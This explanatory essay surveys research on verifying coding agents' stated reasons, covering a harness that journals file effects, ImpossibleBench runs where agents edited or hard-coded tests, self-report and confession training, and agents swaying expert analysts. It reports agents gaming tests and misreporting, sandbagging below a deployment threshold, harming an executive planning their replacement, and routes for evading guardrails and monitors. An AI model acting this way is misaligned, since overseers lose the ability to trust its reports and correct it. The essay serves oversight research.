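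EPISTEME's harness records the contents of the project folder before and after every call and keeps the differences. Many harnesses don't do this. For example, the shell tool in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) doesn't track which files a command touched, and its description includes an instruction to run a separate command if the agent needs to know.

After the comparison, a checking program looks for conflicts between the declared type and the observed effects. The harness then adds an entry to the journal. This is what the entry could look like for the command that comments out line 22 of a test file. The details and field names are invented, but the contents follow the paper's list of what an entry holds:

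```json
{
  "call": 14,
  "declaration": {
    "type": "test-hypothesis",
    "reason": "Find out whether line 22 is the only assertion that fails."
  },
  "tool": "bash",
  "arguments": {
    "command": "sed -i '22 s/^/# /' test.py && python test.py"
  },
  "exit_code": 0,
  "output": "All tests passed",
  "effects": {
    "test.py": {
      "removed": "    assert total([]) == 1",
      "added": "#     assert total([]) == 1"
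    },
    "git_head_moved": false
  },
  "findings": [
    "CONTRADICTION: declared read-only, but test.py changed",
    "WARNING: read-only command contains 'sed -i'",
    "PROTECTED: test.py is on the operator's list"
  ]
}
```

(An assertion is a line in a test that states the expected result. An exit code of 0 means that the command finished without an error, and the `git_head_moved` field shows whether the agent saved a new version of the project.)

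The agent wrote the declaration and the command, and the harness wrote everything from the exit code down. The command triggers all three kinds of finding.

A contradiction proves that the declared type was false. The agent declared an experiment that should change nothing, and a file changed.

A warning marks a call as suspicious but doesn't prove anything. Here the command triggers one because it contains `sed -i`, which edits a file in place. When the agent has declared a read-only type, deletion commands and redirecting output to a file also trigger a warning. A `change-state` or `revert` call that changed nothing triggers one too. The text of a command is weak evidence of what it does, because deleting a file that doesn't exist has no effect, and a Python script can overwrite files without containing any of the words the checker looks for.

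A protected-file finding flags any change to a file the operator has listed, whatever type the agent declared for the command. It does not prevent the change, because correcting a wrong test can be legitimate.

Even together, the three findings don't prove that the agent cheated, because a temporary experiment would produce the same entry. A reviewer would have to look for a later `revert` call that restores the line.

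Comparing files after every call catches edits that are undone before the task ends. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced a failing assertion with a statement that does nothing, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. Comparing only the first and last versions would have shown no change to the tests. EPISTEME would have recorded both edits, but it would miss an edit that a single command makes and then undoes.

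The journal is outside the project folder, so the agent can't rewrite it, and it survives if the agent crashes. EPISTEME's sandbox confines commands to that folder and blocks network access, so every lasting effect appears where the harness checks. An agent with network access could delete a record on a remote server without changing any local file, and the checker would find nothing to contradict a declaration of `collect-info`.

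### Monitor mode and guardrail mode

In monitor mode, the harness rejects only incomplete or malformed declarations. It runs every other command and records the findings without acting on them.

In guardrail mode, the harness also refuses to run a command if the agent declares a read-only type but the command contains an operation that changes files. It would therefore block the `sed` command above before it reached the test file.

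The agent could resubmit the command as `change-state` and the harness would run it, so the guardrail corrects the label but doesn't prevent the edit. The agent could also switch to the editing tool, which needs no type.

A model trying to evade the guardrail could keep its read-only label and make the change with a few lines of Python. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists several kinds of shell command that "run more than they show", including commands whose name is stored in a variable. It argues that a harness should run a command without asking only if the harness interprets every character exactly as the shell will, and acknowledges that its own harness doesn't yet do so. Searching for suspicious operations, as EPISTEME does, is a much looser test. It should catch careless labels but probably not deliberate evasion.

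Comparing the files is more reliable, but it happens after the command has run. Bobadilla and colleagues suggest that a stricter harness could then stop the agent or restore the folder, much as Caper rolls back changes that its reviewer rejects. They didn't test this, and their experiment used only monitor mode, so it provides no evidence on how well the guardrail works.

### An experiment with impossible tests

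In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created programming tasks that an agent can complete only by cheating. They used a language model to alter the tests for 103 difficult problems, each asking for one function. In the "one-off" version of each task, one assertion expects a wrong answer. For example, the description might imply that the function should return 2 for some input, but the test requires 3. In the "conflicting" version, the tests require two different answers for the same input.

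An honest agent should report the faulty test. An agent that makes the tests pass has either altered them or written code that exploits the fault, for instance by returning 3 for that one input.

Bobadilla and colleagues ran EPISTEME on all 206 tasks with two open-weight models. The agent had up to three attempts and an hour per task, and it saw which tests had failed. Of the 412 runs, 12 ended in server errors or timeouts, and the agent cheated in 49 of the other 400.

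The agents cheated on 21% of the one-off tasks and 4% of the conflicting ones. The second rate is probably lower because a single exception in the code can satisfy one wrong assertion but not two that contradict each other.

For each of the 49 runs, the researchers located the calls that carried out the cheat. Two people then independently judged whether the agent's stated reasons disclosed it, without knowing which model had written them or what the checker had found. A run counted as exposed if the reasons disclosed the cheating or the effects contradicted a declared type.

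| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Agent altered the tests | 13 | 3 | 16 |
| Agent fitted its code to the faulty test | 5 | 28 | 33 |
| Reasons disclosed the cheating | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Share of cheating runs exposed | 78% | 97% | 90% |

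The 95% confidence interval for the overall share is 78% to 96%. With so few runs, the gap between the models could be due to chance. It could also be due to differences in how they cheated. Qwen mostly altered tests, and at least three of the five undisclosed runs involved an altered test.

The two raters agreed on 46 of the 49 runs and settled the other three by discussion. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.72. This is lower than the raw 94% because most of the reasons disclosed the cheating, so the raters would often have agreed by chance. If they had settled all three disagreements the other way, the number of disclosed runs would still have been between 41 and 47.

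In four tasks, the test file couldn't run, so changing it may have been a genuine repair. Without those four runs, the share exposed is 40 of 45, or 89%.

### Why the mechanical check added nothing

Many of the reasons were frank. One agent wrote that it was adding "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests." This is easy to recognise as cheating, but only if someone reads it.

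In all three runs where the checker found a contradiction, the agent had already disclosed the cheating in its reasons. The researchers would still have exposed 44 of the 49 runs without the checker, but only three with the checker alone.

The checker did so little partly because agents made most of their changes with file tools, whose type the harness assigns. Of the 2,126 calls that the journal classed as changes, 94% used these tools. Every agent that fitted its code to a faulty test did so with a file tool, so the checker could not act on 33 of the 49 cheats. The agents used the shell mostly to look around and run tests, and declared 96% of their 3,714 shell commands read-only.

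Bobadilla and colleagues point out that the check would also cover file edits if agents had to declare a type for them. This would catch an agent that labelled a permanent edit to a test as an experiment. It would be much less effective against code that exploits a faulty test. An agent that adds a hard-coded answer can truthfully declare `change-state`, because the edit changes the file and is part of the result.

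Honest agents also declare `change-state` for their edits, so the declaration barely helps a reviewer detect cheating. The seven types distinguish inspecting from changing, but a reviewer of these runs needs to know whether a change is honest. A more useful claim would be "this function also works on inputs that the tests don't contain", which the harness could check with hidden tests. Ghosh ran such tests on finished code, but to score the agents rather than to check a declaration.

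The harness can detect altered tests without a declaration. If the operator had listed the test file as protected, the harness would have flagged all 16 runs in which the agent changed it, including at least three of the five runs that weren't exposed. The researchers' 90% figure excludes protected-file findings.

The operator could also make the tests read-only. On a harder set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that this prevented tampering and let agents do honest work about as well as before, though agents could still write code that exploited the tests. Either measure would be inconvenient in ordinary projects, where agents often have good reason to edit tests.

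The types may be more useful for deciding which reasons to read. The journal holds 6,998 calls. If reading each reason took five seconds (an invented figure), reading them all would take almost 10 hours. Reading only the 2,126 classed as changes would take about 3 hours, and would include every case of code fitted to a faulty test. If an agent kept a file edit out of this shorter list by calling it read-only, the contradiction check would flag it. But the harness already detects which calls changed a file, so it could make much the same list without asking the agent for a type.

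A reviewer can also use the record of effects to clear some runs almost immediately. In 72 of its 197 runs, Qwen read the files, ran the tests and stopped without changing anything. Since the sandbox confines all lasting effects to the project folder, the reviewer can rule out both forms of cheating in those runs without reading any of the reasons. The agent's final message might still be wrong about what it found.

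The models also worked differently. In the journals, reading made up 54% of Qwen's calls and 25% of Mistral's, and Mistral spent much more of its time alternating between changes and experiments. A rule that flagged unusual sequences of types would therefore need separate settings for each model.

### What the experiment leaves out

The 90% is the share of known cheats that the agents described. The researchers already knew which 49 runs to examine and which calls in them mattered. A reviewer in ordinary use would have to find those runs and calls first, and the experiment doesn't measure how many a reviewer would find.

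The paper also does not report false alarms. The raters judged only the cheating runs, so nobody counted how many of the other 351 runs gave reasons that sounded like an admission. A reason such as "handle the empty list separately, as the tests expect" could accompany either a hard-coded answer or a correct solution.

The checker may also raise false alarms. An agent could easily declare `test-hypothesis` for a command that also writes a small temporary script. The type would be wrong but harmless. Many test programs save cache files when they run, so the checker has to ignore those files or it will contradict honest `verify` calls. The checker found contradictions in 6% of the cheating runs, but the paper doesn't report how many of the other 351 runs it found them in. If it found them in about 21, the rate would be the same, and a contradiction would not be evidence that the agent had cheated.

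The paper doesn't report how long reviewing took, how much text the declarations added, how often the harness rejected a declaration, or whether writing them made the agents better or worse at their tasks. There were no runs of the same models without declarations, which would be needed to answer the last question.

The same runs would also have shown whether the declarations work better than an ordinary log. Zhong and colleagues gave language models the transcripts of agents that had cheated on tasks from the same set. The agents did not have to explain each step, but the models still caught 86% to 89% of the cheats. EPISTEME's 90% is no clear improvement, although the two studies used different agents and readers, so the comparison doesn't prove that the declarations were unnecessary.

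Both studies got these results on tasks that involve writing one function, where a hard-coded answer is easy to see. On tasks spread over many files, the automated readers caught only 42% to 65% of the cheats. In one case, the reader accepted an agent's claim that it had kept an outdated setting for "backward compatibility", although the task was to stop using that setting. A declared reason might help more on such tasks, because the code is harder to judge without one, but it could also mislead more.

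Ghosh comes closest to showing what requiring an explanation adds. In his experiments, three Claude models cheated 55 times on impossible tasks of the same kind. While they worked, Sonnet and Opus never mentioned a cheat in text the user could see (0 of 52), mostly because they wrote no such text. Afterwards, the harness prompted each model for a final report on what it had changed and why, and the models named the cheat in all 55 reports. A language model that read only the final reports caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest runs, so a flag multiplies the odds that a run involved cheating by about 40. Fixed rules applied to the record of commands, files and network use caught 27 of the 55.

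This result supports the idea that agents disclose much more when someone asks. It also suggests that one question at the end could replace EPISTEME's reason for every call. That would take less work, but the answer would arrive too late to stop anything. Others need to repeat the result, because Ghosh works alone and built the logging software himself, and because asking for "anything they should know" invited candour.

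Having to justify every step may also have deterred some of EPISTEME's agents from cheating, a benefit that a count of exposed cheats would not measure. Changing the instructions had a similar effect on Sonnet. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to them, Sonnet cheated on 6 of 60 tasks instead of 22. A rule against writing special cases for tests cut the number to 1.

Requiring a reason for every command might work better if the agent could also report that it was stuck. None of EPISTEME's seven types means "I can't do this honestly." When Zhong and colleagues let agents end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the harder tasks with conflicting tests fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Letting a model like GPT-5 stop and ask for help could prevent more cheating than requiring reasons would expose.

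### Why the candour might not last

The agents in the experiment weren't penalized for being frank. EPISTEME ran in monitor mode, so even a damning reason didn't stop a command or reduce a score. The researchers also don't mention any instruction against changing the tests or fitting code to them. An agent that sees hard-coding as an acceptable way to make the tests pass has no motive to hide it.

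Training could change that. Suppose a developer trained a model inside EPISTEME, rewarding it for passing the tests and penalising it whenever it admitted to cheating in its reasons. Of the 49 cheating runs, 44 would be penalised and five would keep the full reward. The model could improve its score by cheating less or by writing more reasons like those in the five unpenalised runs. If disclosure fell from 90% to a hypothetical 30% of cheating runs, a reviewer who relied on the reasons would miss 34 of the 49 instead of five.

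A model could avoid contradictions even more easily by learning to declare `change-state` whenever it was unsure. The number of contradictions would then fall even if the model had not become more honest.

Experiments on models' written reasoning, which is similar to these declared reasons, suggest that this risk is real. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises several studies in which training against a monitor that read the model's reasoning led the model to hide its cheating instead of stopping. In one of the studies it cites, training that judged only the model's output also made the reasoning less revealing. A developer could therefore end up with less candid reasons even without ever penalising one.

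The effect may arise even without a penalty. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a model that had learned from documents to conceal product defects. It then learned from further documents that a monitor would read its reasoning and might have it shut down. The model still denied defects but made its strategy harder to detect, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of the deceptive answers. Further training to make the reasoning easier to monitor then reversed much of this, so a loss of candour need not be permanent.

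If reasons become less reliable, the comparison with observed effects becomes more important, because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) tests a similar comparison on software tools whose descriptions may be false. The test used eight harmless tools and a malicious version of each that kept the original description. Rules that used the descriptions, a trace of each tool's requests to the operating system, and its observed effects judged 88% of the 16 tools correctly. Adding source code analysis revealed more dangerous behaviour, but the rules also blocked more harmless tools.

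## Whether agents' accounts of their own actions are true

EPISTEME's checker can prove that a declared type was false, but it can't tell whether the reason next to it was the agent's real one. A stated reason can be false. It can also be true but leave out what the reviewer needed to know, or the agent may have composed it after deciding on other grounds. These are invented examples for the agent that switched off line 22 of a test file:

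| Failure | Stated reason | What was really the case | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reason | "Line 22 calls a function that no longer exists." | The function exists | Compare the claim with the code |
| Omission | "I'm switching off line 22 to see whether the other tests pass." | The agent had also seen that line 22 exposes a real bug | Plant a fact that the agent ought to mention, and look for it |
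| Reason composed afterwards | "Line 22 contradicts the documentation." | The agent had already decided when it noticed this | Change the documentation and see whether the agent acts differently |

A reason composed after the action is the hardest to detect, because what it states may be true. Suppose an agent says it switched off line 22 because the documentation contradicts it. If the agent switches the line off in 60 of 100 runs when the documentation contradicts it, and in 58 of 100 runs when the two agree, the contradiction had little to do with the decision.

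Another test is to ask whether branch A is older than branch B and then, in a new session, whether B is older than A. An agent that keeps answering yes to both, with a plausible reason each time, is probably fitting its reasons to its answers.

A reason that didn't motivate an action can still justify it. A deletion the user authorised is permitted even if the agent only found the authorisation when filling in the justification field. The real motive matters more when a reviewer wants to predict what the agent will do next.

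### Planting a hint

The best-known experiment on omissions is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then repeated the question with a hint pointing to one of the options. When the hint influenced the answer, they checked whether the model's chain of thought mentioned the hint.

Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were more worrying. In one, the model read that it had gained unauthorised access to the system, saw the answer, and had to decide whether to use it.

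When the models had used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For the group of hints that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the omissions weren't just a result of brevity. A reviewer therefore shouldn't take a long explanation as a sign of candour.

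In a second experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings that rewarded them for choosing the wrong answer when a hint pointed to it. The models learned to do this in more than 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and the hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument for fish that has all three faults: it makes a false claim, omits the hint, and defends an answer that the model chose for another reason.

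The researchers also tried to make a model more candid by training it on harder mathematics and programming problems, where it needed its written reasoning more. At first it mentioned hints more often, with relative increases of 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another. The rate then levelled off at 28% and 20% respectively.

A model's answers vary between attempts, so some switches to the hinted option happen by chance. Suppose that, with a hint present, 30 of 100 answers move to the hinted option and 10 move to each of the two other options. About 10 of the 30 would probably have moved anyway. If 9 of the 30 chains of thought mention the hint, that is 30% of all switches to the hinted option, but 45% of the roughly 20 that the hint caused. When the hint points to the right answer, the model may also have switched because it solved the question on the second attempt.

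Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test mistakes incomplete accounts for unfaithful ones. A model's computation involves a huge number of numerical operations, and any account in ordinary language must leave most of it out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed to reason for longer.

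This is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but it doesn't help a reviewer much. If an agent took its password from a file it had no permission to open, a reviewer who never learns this will make the same mistake whether the agent hid the fact or merely left it out.

Anthropic gives a better reason for caution, which is that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model may have to work through its real reasons in writing, which would make them harder to leave out.

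### What reaches the reader

The 2025 rates belong to models that are now old. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applied the hint test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and separated the hidden reasoning from the answer that a user sees. A hint influenced the answer in 10,506 cases:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both (by subtraction) | 32.3% |
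| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The hidden reasoning contained an acknowledgement of the hint in about 88% of cases, while the visible answer contained one in about 33%. In some models the gap was widest for hints that involved something unethical, which a reviewer would most want to know about. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2025) also reports systematic underreporting across more than 9,000 test cases on 11 models.

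The 88% figure doesn't show that models have become more candid since 2025, because the experiments used different models and the result also depends on how strictly the judge defines a mention. A judge may count any reference to the hint, or only a statement that the answer relied on it.

The difference between the two channels is more useful, because the same judge applied the same standard to both. The reviewer in Codex can't read the hidden reasoning, so it relies on the channel where the models didn't mention most of the hints. However, the models in the experiment were asked only to answer a question, not to say what had influenced their answer. An agent that must explain a command might disclose more, as the agent did in 44 of EPISTEME's 49 cheating runs.

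### Training an agent to report itself

A developer can also directly train agents to disclose their own misbehaviour. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) gave agents a tool called `report_scheming()` and trained them to call it whenever they covertly did something the user would object to.

They first put each model in 45 artificial environments, each with a user task and a hidden side task that conflicted with it. This produced about 400 pairs of contrasting runs per model. A labeller who knew the hidden task marked every tool call that contributed to it, and the researchers inserted a call to the reporting tool next to each one. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further to produce runs like the edited ones.

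The training attached one small habit, reporting, to covert misconduct. It did not aim to make the agent honest in general or to change its goals. Lee and colleagues compare this with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its rules by exploiting its tendency to continue a pattern. Developers find that tendency hard to suppress, so a report that has become part of the pattern of misconduct should be hard to suppress too.

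The 15 test environments came from three existing benchmarks and differed from those in training. They covered coding, system administration and office work, with up to 70 tools. The median run had between 39 and 51 tool calls, about twice as many as in training. In each environment, the agent had a covert aim, such as leaving a weakness in the code it wrote or favouring one supplier.

The main measure was the rate of undetected successful attacks:

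P(attack succeeds) × P(undetected | attack succeeds)

An agent can score well on this by failing at the attack or by reporting it. The training was meant to affect only the reporting, and in tests on GPT-4.1 the attacks did go on succeeding after training. If we assume that they succeeded exactly as often as before, and that nothing detected them before training, the results imply these reporting rates:

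| Model | Undetected successful attacks before training | After training | Implied share of successful attacks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% | 78% |

The agents almost never filed a report on a harmless run, which matters at least as much to a reviewer with limited time as the drop in undetected attacks. Lee and colleagues allowed their comparison monitors a 5% false alarm rate. If 20 of 10,000 runs were harmful, as in the earlier example with actions, that rate would produce 499 false alarms. If agents reported 89% of the harmful runs and 0.1% of the harmless ones, the reviewer would receive about 28 reports, 18 of them correct. The 0.1% is an invented figure, because the post describes the rate only as near zero.

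The agents also reported misconduct that was hard to see from outside. When an agent keeps booking the more expensive of two flights, no single booking looks suspicious, but the agent has the hidden instruction in its own context. Monitors with the 5% false alarm rate missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents reported. The monitors matched or outperformed the reports when a single tool call revealed the attack, such as a download of malicious software.

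Training a model to refuse or ignore hidden instructions also reduced undetected attacks, but it could do more damage than self-report training. After being trained to ignore hidden instructions, GPT-4.1 followed harmless instructions from its operator only 4% of the time, down from 97%, because it had learned to ignore anything that looked like a side task. Self-report training largely preserved the ability to follow harmless instructions.

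### When an agent doesn't report

Lee and colleagues then used GPT-5 to rewrite the agent's instructions over ten rounds, looking for versions that defeated each defence. Self-reporting was most vulnerable to instructions that presented the covert task as routine and legitimate. Monitors did worse when the agent buried the harmful step among many ordinary ones. An approach that defeated one defence usually didn't defeat the other, so using both gave the lowest rate of undetected attacks.

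As the weakness to relabelling shows, an agent trained to report misconduct will report only what it recognises as misconduct. An overeager agent, such as one that reads "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, believes its action is fine and has no hidden aim to report. Self-report training therefore targets a different danger from overeagerness, which causes the most trouble in auto mode.

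In the main experiments, someone had told the agent to misbehave. Other tests gave the agent no such instruction. It ran a company's inbox, discovered that an executive wanted to replace it, and had an opportunity to harm him. Training on instructed misconduct carried over to this setting, and more so as the number of training pairs grew from 42 to 131 and then 395. This is encouraging, because a real agent with a hidden aim probably wouldn't have received it in writing.

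All three models are much weaker than those in current commercial agents. The post also includes no results on whether the habit survives further training. If later training ended the run whenever the agent made a report, or lowered the run's score, the agent could improve its results by not reporting.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) deals with that incentive directly. A confession is a separate report that the model writes after its answer, when the harness sends a message asking for one. It contains:

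- every instruction and objective, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
- an assessment of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls

During training, one grader scores the answer and another scores only the confession, for accuracy and completeness. The confession's score never affects the answer's score. If a model cheats and admits it, it therefore keeps any reward the cheating earned and gets a further reward for the admission.

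OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure is a share of all cases, including those without misconduct, so the share of misconduct that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

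An OpenAI experiment shows why the separation might work. A weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. In one task, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The grader was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence whatever its real length. During training, the grader became worse at noticing broken instructions in the answers. But the confessions, scored by the same grader, became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

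Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain this with some simple arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a trick. Training will favour the trick. When it comes to the confession, the model can deny the trick or admit it. Admission earns more on average if

P(grader accepts a true admission) > P(grader accepts a false denial)

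Even if the grader accepts half of all false denials, a model that cheated does better by admitting it, as long as the grader accepts more than half of true admissions. True admissions should be easy to verify, because the model can point to the exact line where it cheated, and checking one line is easier than searching a whole program for faults.

The argument is weaker when misconduct leaves no obvious trace. Most reports of good behaviour are true, so a grader has to accept most of them. A false report that looks just like the true ones will pass too, perhaps 95% of the time, so the model gains little or nothing by admitting what it did. A reviewer most needs the confession in these cases, because the evidence alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

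Most of the failures OpenAI found were more innocent. The instructions were ambiguous, or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. An overeager agent could fail in the same way, by listing "tidy the pull request" as an objective it had met. The section on judgement calls might still help if the agent wrote there that it had taken "clean up" to include overwriting the branch. A reviewer could act on that sentence without deciding whether the agent was honest.

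Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the objective it had failed and less likely to say only that it was unsure.

Results on one test appeared to get worse. In this test, the model had learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it scored above 50%, and it gave wrong answers on purpose. In most of the failures, the trained model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay below the limit. This counts as an omission in the table above because everything the model said was true but it left out its motive.

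A confession also covers only the questions in its form, while a chain of thought, as Barak and colleagues note, can reveal problems that nobody knew to ask about. In their tests, a monitor looking for the influence of things like hints often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. But confessions worked even for answers that the model had produced without a chain of thought.

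Ghosh got candid final reports from three Claude models just by asking for them, so some candour may be possible without special training. Training might still help keep the reports candid when other pressures would make them less so. OpenAI calls its work a proof of concept, with little data and computing power by its standards, and hasn't shown that the effect lasts in larger training runs.

### How training can produce pleasing reasons

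A model loses nothing by confessing truthfully, because it has already acted. But when an agent asks permission, giving an honest reason may lead the reviewer to refuse.

Suppose a developer trains an agent in a harness like that of Codex and rewards only finished tasks. No grader ever scores the justification. Now take 100 occasions on which the quickest way to finish goes beyond what the user authorised. With these invented approval rates, each approved action finishes the task:

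| Reason the agent writes | Approved | Tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| "The user didn't ask for this, but it's the quickest fix." | 10 of 100 | 10 |
| "This is a routine step that the task requires." | 40 of 100 | 40 |

Training strengthens whatever precedes a reward, so the agent will learn to write the second sentence whether or not it is true. The developer has unintentionally produced performative justifications, without ever rewarding a reason directly.

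Checking can change the result. If the reviewer verifies the second claim and refuses every action where it finds the claim false, a check that catches a share c of the false claims leaves 40 × (1 − c) approvals. The frank sentence gets more approvals only when c is above 75%. A weaker check reduces the approvals for false reasons, but they still get more than frank ones. Giving the agent a permitted route to the goal would also help. If that route finished 60 of the 100 tasks, training would favour it over both sentences.

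Rewarding agents for the reasons they give would probably make those reasons less truthful. If a grader gives points for clear and reassuring explanations, an agent can earn them without telling the truth. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* summarises studies that found something similar with chains of thought, where training against a monitor taught models to hide their cheating.

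### Keeping graders away from the reasons

Developers have responded to that danger by separating the chain of thought, a model's step-by-step reasoning, from the reward. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores. According to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the chain of thought, so that models do not learn to evade the monitors that read it.

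OpenAI hasn't always managed to follow this guideline. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses an incident in which graders saw the reasoning of recent OpenAI models during some of their training. OpenAI presented evidence that the mistake hadn't made the reasoning less useful to monitors, and Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

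OpenAI has a practical reason to protect the chain of thought. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitoring as one of the company's main layers of protection and explains that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat than if it doesn't. OpenAI has also found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which makes it harder for them to hide things there. Justifications lack this safeguard because the agent writes them for a reader and can choose every word.

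Developers could apply the same separation to justifications. In Codex, the justification is a field inside the tool call, so a grader that sees the agent's actions but not its hidden reasoning would still see the justification unless the harness blanked out that field first. Blanking it out would be easy, and Claude Code already removes the agent's explanations before its classifier makes a decision.

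Hiding the justification field from the grader wouldn't be enough. In the example with 100 requests, no grader saw the justifications, but the agent still learned to write pleasing ones because it needed the reviewer's approval to finish. During training, the reviewer would also have to decide without the justification, using only the action, the user's messages and the observed effects, so that the agent would gain nothing by writing a persuasive one.

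The agent would also gain nothing by writing a useful reason, so the quality of its justifications would depend on its instructions and on habits from the rest of its training. A developer could add a separate reward for honesty, as in the confession experiments. For each request, one system would decide whether the action could run, and another would score the justification against later evidence. An agent that truthfully wrote "the user didn't ask for this" would earn the honesty reward without affecting the decision.

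The confession experiments didn't test this arrangement, and it could fail once the agent was in use, because a reviewer would read the justifications and refuse some actions because of what they said. If the developer later trained a new model on those sessions and treated approved actions as successes, the model would again be rewarded for giving reasons that please the reviewer.

*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout* notes that training on a model's output alone can also make its reasoning less revealing, so separating the two doesn't fully protect the reasoning. OpenAI reports, however, that reinforcement learning at today's scale doesn't seem to make models much harder to monitor.

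A developer who keeps the chain of thought out of the reward can use it to check the agent's justifications. If the reasoning reads "commenting out line 22 is the fastest way to get a pass" and the justification reads "line 22 contradicts the documentation", a monitor with access to both can flag the mismatch. OpenAI found that monitors do better when they can ask the model follow-up questions and read the reasoning behind its replies. In more than half of the cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, the hidden reasoning contained an acknowledgement that the answer left out, so a monitor with access to both could have found many omissions. But the developer couldn't use the monitor's flags as a penalty in training, because the agent might learn to make its reasoning match its justifications.

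## How an agent's arguments affect the people who review its work

Even an agent that gives only true reasons can sway its reviewer, because it chooses which true reasons to give. Claude Code's classifier avoids this by never reading the agent's prose, but a person who works with an agent reads its arguments throughout the day. In October 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how much such arguments affect what experts do.

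### Four choices and a coin

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this by asking 50 professional analysts to do a realistic statistical task with Claude Code. The analysts all had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to work out from data what caused what.

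The task concerned a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised a voluntary advisory service. The analyst had to recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or discontinue it, and the cooperative's board wanted to see a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Four choices of method came first, each between two options that a competent analyst could defend. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

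| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare productivity levels, adjusting for other differences between farms | Compare how much each group of farms changed over time |
| Farms covered | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms that produce more count for more |

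For each analyst, separate coin flips decided which option the agent would favour on each of the four choices and the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for the assigned option, without distorting the data, and to change its position if the evidence contradicted it.

When an expert and an agent agree in ordinary work, both may have recognised the better option. The coin rules out that explanation. The agent would have argued just as readily for the other side, so the fact that it recommended an option carried no information about which was better, and the ratio in the formula from the first section was exactly one. The analyst could still learn something from its arguments, but the agent didn't present the equally honest case for the other option.

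### How often the agent's side won

Across four method choices, analysts took the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. OBOZ.UA's *Чи може ШІ маніпулювати нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives the rate for each choice: 92% for the measure of productivity, 90% for the weighting, 82% for the method of comparison and 81% for the farms covered.

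For their main estimate, Herdagdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when the agent opposed it. The gap was 72 percentage points. If no analyst reacted against the agent's advice, the side the agent took determined about 72 of every 100 choices. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way. About half of those matched the agent's side by chance, so about 86 of every 100 choices matched it overall.

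Some analysts had stated a preference before the agent made its case. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that 60% of them switched when the agent argued for the other option, and 6% when it agreed with them. After allowing for analysts who would change their minds for their own reasons, as the 6% did, Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect of the agent's disagreement at 53 percentage points. Forming an opinion first, which is common advice for people who use AI systems, therefore gave these analysts only partial protection.

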